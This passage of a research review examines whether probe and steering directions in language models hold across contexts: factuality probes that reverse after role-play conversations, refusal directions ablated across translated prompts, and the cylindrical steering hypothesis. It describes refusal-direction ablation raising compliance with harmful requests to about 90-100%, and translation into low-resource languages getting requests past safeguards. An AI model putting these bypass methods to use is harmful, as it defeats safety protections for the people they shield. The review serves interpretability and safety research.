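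A probe trained only on questions with no preceding conversation reversed when researchers told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. The probe's margin for new science questions became negative. A direction for ethics reversed in the same way, and both results also appeared in Qwen3-14B.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this first probe had learned to detect the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. So they added opposite-day examples to the training data, with the true answers still labelled as factual. This is the same remedy as computing a truth direction from both plain and negated statements. Later results use the improved probe unless stated otherwise.

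They then replayed two conversations produced by other models, as if Gemma had written the replies. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about each conversation's topic became negative. The model's own answers changed too, as the table shows.

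| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The consciousness results depend on treating "No" as the factual answer to questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, and some philosophers would dispute that answer. The chakra conversation mostly avoids this problem, and the reversal there was at least as clear.

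A developer who tested the probe only on general facts would have concluded that it still worked, but a lie detector built on it would have accepted the model's false claims about chakras and flagged the corrections as lies. Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction that gives consistent answers without using labels, often did worse than chance after a conversation, even on general facts.

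### Role-play or changed beliefs?

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations change to fit the role it is playing, while its underlying knowledge stays the same. Several of their experiments support this. When they replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with each speaker. Conversations that Gemma itself took part in had much the same effect as replayed ones. When they added a final exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticized its earlier replies, the margin partly recovered.

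Stories had much less effect. The margin for questions about a civilization inside the sun hardly moved after a science-fiction story on that subject. A story about a conscious language model also named Gemma had somewhat more effect, but far less than the conversations did. The content alone therefore doesn't explain the reversal, and it seems to matter that the model appears to have made the claims itself.

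The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change on the topic questions. The small model may be worse at using a long context. If so, a steering method that looks stable in a small model could be less stable in a larger one.

Another explanation fits most of these results. The improved probe may still have tracked which answers suit the current speaker, because opposite day is only one of many situations where those answers differ from the true ones. If so, the model might represent the truth about chakras along some other direction throughout the conversation. A researcher could look for such a direction by training a probe on many role-plays and testing it on a new one.

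### Steering before and after the conversation

Most of these results concern reading a direction. To test steering, Lampinen and colleagues computed a different direction from the activation just before the model answers. This direction predicts whether the answer will be "Yes". With no preceding conversation, adding it made "Yes" more likely, as intended. After the chakra conversation, adding it made "No" more likely on the chakra questions. On the consciousness questions, adding it had similar effects before and after the conversation.

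The factuality margin reversed in both conversations, so a reversed margin does not mean that steering will reverse too. The steering result is also narrower than a reversal of "honesty", because the vector makes the model say yes whether or not yes is the true answer.

Lampinen and colleagues list several other limits. They tested few conversations and few concepts, and did not find out how the changes happen. They read factuality after the answer, so they could not easily test whether the factuality direction affects behaviour. Asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing.

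Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *Representations in Motion*. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either to answer honestly or to lie, then computed a factuality direction for each condition at every layer. The two directions were nearly parallel at first, began to rotate apart at about layer 9, and were almost opposite in later layers. The same happened when they told the model to agree with a user's false opinion, and when it played roles such as a salesperson who benefits from exaggerating. It also happened with left and right when the model had to describe a scene from another person's position, so the rotation isn't specific to lying.

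Steering a lying model with a vector computed from honest answers could therefore have the intended effect in an early layer and the reverse effect in a late one. Yang and colleagues did not test steering, but they copied the outputs of a few attention heads from the lying condition into the honest one. This made false answers more likely and rotated the factuality direction, whereas copying the outputs of randomly chosen heads did almost nothing. They conclude that the behaviour and the rotation probably share a cause, not that the rotation causes the lie.

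It is uncertain whether this explains the reversed conversations. In Gemma, the reversal was already present about a third of the way through the network, in the first layers where the probe could reliably detect factuality. Lampinen and colleagues found no earlier layers where the topic questions had the right sign. A long conversation may change what the model retrieves, while an instruction to lie changes how it uses a fact after retrieving it.

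### Refusal in many languages

The refusal direction still works well when prompts are translated, even though translation changes almost every word. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. They computed a refusal direction by difference in means and ablated it at every layer and token. They counted how many of 572 harmful requests the model answered in each language.

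Ablating the English refusal direction made models answer far more of these requests in every language. Refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. In Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, ablating any one of these directions generally raised compliance to around 90% or more. Adding a refusal direction reduced compliance to nearly zero in most languages.

The refusal directions from different languages were roughly parallel, which explains why they were interchangeable. But the models separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages than in English. Wang and colleagues think this is why translating a harmful request sometimes gets it past a model's safeguards. The translated request does not move the activation far enough along the refusal direction.

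Yoruba was the exception, and the only clearly low-resource language in the study, meaning one with little text and few tools for training models. Llama-3.1-8B already answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 2% in English. Adding the English vector to Gemma-2-9B lowered compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) therefore repeated the experiment in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered.

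| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 88% | 92% |
| English | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Bashkir | 6% | 44% | 72% | 85% |
| Tajik | 33% | 72% | 89% | 92% |

The model rarely refuses in Bashkir or Tajik, so the high percentages in the last two columns are misleading. Ivanova corrects for this by calculating how much of the remaining gap to 100% each ablation closes. Removing the English direction closes 81% of the gap in Bashkir, while removing the Belarusian one closes only 13%. Removing the Bashkir direction makes the model answer fewer harmful requests in Bashkir.

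By the same formula, the direction from Tajik closes 63% of the gap in Belarusian and 30% in English, so its effect on refusal is weak and uneven but clearly present. Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Tajik.

These failures probably result more from how the researcher found the vector than from how the model stores refusal. A difference in means between harmful and harmless requests can capture refusal only if the model treats them differently. If it answers both kinds of request in Bashkir, the difference mostly reflects their topics. The layer may also have been wrong. At layer 30, where Ivanova computed the English direction, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it, but the two were more closely aligned around layers 35 to 40. All these results come from one model and from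 machine translations that no native speaker checked.

Adding refusal was harder than removing it. The English vector reduced compliance from 25% to 1% in Belarusian, but compliance remained at 41% in Bashkir, down from 88%, and 43% in Tajik, down from 92%. A developer who relied on this vector for safety would give Bashkir and Tajik speakers much weaker protection.

### Why refusal transfers better than factuality

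These cases differ most clearly in what the new context changes. Translating a harmful request doesn't change its meaning, so a safety-trained model should still refuse it. The chakra conversation changes which answer fits what the model has already said. This matches Tan and colleagues' observation that vectors transfer better when the model's ordinary behaviour is similar in both settings. It also fits Nguyen and colleagues' finding that a negation vector carried over from English to other languages, because words for "not" have the same function in all of them. Directions seem to do worse when the task itself changes, and Subbiah and colleagues saw style vectors weaken on emails and summaries.

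Safety training may also make refusal unusually easy to steer. It trains a model to respond similarly to many kinds of harmful requests, and one shared direction is a simple way to do that. Training puts no comparable pressure on a model to represent every true statement alike, especially if the model also learns to write fiction, play roles and report other people's beliefs.

But the experiments also used different methods, which makes their results harder to compare. Wang and colleagues mostly used ablation, which removes a direction regardless of its sign and so would not show whether a context had reversed it. Their experiments that added the vector are better evidence that its sign stays the same. They also tested single requests, not long conversations in which the model had already agreed to help. A fairer comparison would compute refusal and factuality directions in the same model,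 add each after the same role-play, and check whether each still had its original effect.

### The cylindrical account

The same steering vector can help with some inputs and harm others that look much the same. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (ICML 2026) proposes that this happens because concept directions overlap. It still assumes that each concept has a fixed direction, but no longer assumes that the directions of unrelated concepts are perpendicular.

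Take one input with activation r, and let r_c be an activation that would produce fluent text expressing the desired concept. The difference between them is the ideal steering vector for this input, and it forms the *axis* of a cylinder:

v_d = r_c − r

The axis is a sum of contributions from many concepts, whose components perpendicular to the axis cancel out. An ordinary steering vector, computed by averaging over many inputs, does not match the axis exactly, and part of the difference lies in a plane perpendicular to the axis. According to the hypothesis, steering works well if this part points into a *sensitive sector* of the plane, where the target concept outweighs the others, while in other sectors competing concepts delay or suppress the target concept.

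The paper proves that one can estimate the size of the sideways effect from the axis, but not the sector. When there are more concepts than dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can give the same axis. Suppose the target concept has direction T = (1, 1) and two other concepts have directions A = (1, −1) and C = (1, 0). An axis of (4, 0) could be 2T + 2A or T + A + 2C, which contains half as much of the target. Someone who knows only the axis and the steering vector can't tell which mixture is present.

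The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't explain the variation by itself. If T is the same for every input and later layers take the activation's dot product with T, adding v always changes the result by v · T, so overlap alone would never make a vector help one input and harm another. The differences must come from the sector rule or from nonlinear steps in later layers, and the nonlinear explanation doesn't require a cylinder.

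The researchers tested three predictions, mainly on Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. First, they shrank the sideways part of the steering vector in 25 steps. The more of it they kept, the less steering strength they needed to make the concept appear, but the sooner the text broke down. This agrees with the hypothesis. However, keeping more of the sideways part also makes the vector longer, and Raj had found that longer vectors do more damage. A fairer test would rescale the vector to the same length each time.

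Next they tried to predict steerability from the angle θ between the steering vector and the axis, using the formula sin^m θ × cos^n θ. They tried many exponents, and the correlation had a single clear peak, as predicted. Because they chose the best exponents after seeing the data, this is fairly weak support.

The third prediction was that inputs with similar axes would not necessarily respond similarly. The researchers compared pairs of inputs and found almost no correlation (−0.034) between the similarity of their axes and the difference in the strength at which the concept appeared. They take this as evidence that the sector is unpredictable, but noisy measurements or a factor unrelated to sectors would also give a correlation near zero. The theorem rules out only predictions based on the axis and the steering vector, so a method that also uses the prompt might do better.

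They also mapped the space around single inputs more directly. They trained vectors to make the model produce a chosen sentence, used these vectors to define the axis and the plane, and measured how likely the sentence became at different points. The sentence was consistently more likely on one side of the plane than on the other. This is useful evidence that sideways movement matters, but almost any smooth function is higher on one side of a given plane than on the other. The hypothesis is a helpful way to picture why an average vector suits some inputs better than others, but these tests do not favour it over the general account that later layers respond nonlinearly.

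The cylinder hypothesis is compatible with Braun's measure of directional agreement. The measure predicts which behaviours will steer well on average, while under the hypothesis the result for a single input remains uncertain.

### Letting the input choose

If the best direction or layer depends on the input, a steering method could choose it for each input. Several methods, including conditional steering, already adjust the strength of a vector or decide whether to apply it. That can prevent harmful steering, but it can't correct a vector that points the wrong way.

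*Nudging Hidden States* (2026) steers models that answer questions about audio towards step-by-step reasoning, using a new steering vector for each question. It runs the model on the question once with an instruction to reason and once without, and takes the difference between the activations as the vector. Because each vector steers only the question it came from, it doesn't have to transfer to other inputs. But the model has to process each input extra times, and the method needs an instruction that already moves the model towards such reasoning. To avoid the extra runs, the paper also averages these differences over a separate set of spoken questions and uses the average to steer every input, so this vector must transfer to new inputs.

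*Where to Steer* (2026) introduces W2S, a method that learns from ordinary prompts which layer to steer for each input, instead of using a fixed layer. The researchers tested it on altered prompts like those Tan and colleagues used, in which extra text in the system prompt or the user's message encourages or discourages the behaviour. W2S had not seen these versions in training. Steering at a fixed layer shifted the behaviour in the wrong direction for some inputs, and W2S corrected such cases by picking a better layer.

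This test goes outside the training data, and it suggests that failures on single inputs are at least partly predictable. The work of Yang and colleagues offers a possible reason. If a direction reverses partway through the network, steering could work before the reversal and backfire after it. But the altered prompts only add an instruction to the same kinds of question, a much smaller change than a long role-play. In Gemma's conversations, the factuality direction had reversed in every layer where the probe could detect it, so choosing another layer might not have helped. A natural next test would be to replay the chakra conversation and see whether W2S can find a layer where the "Yes" vector still makes the model say yes.
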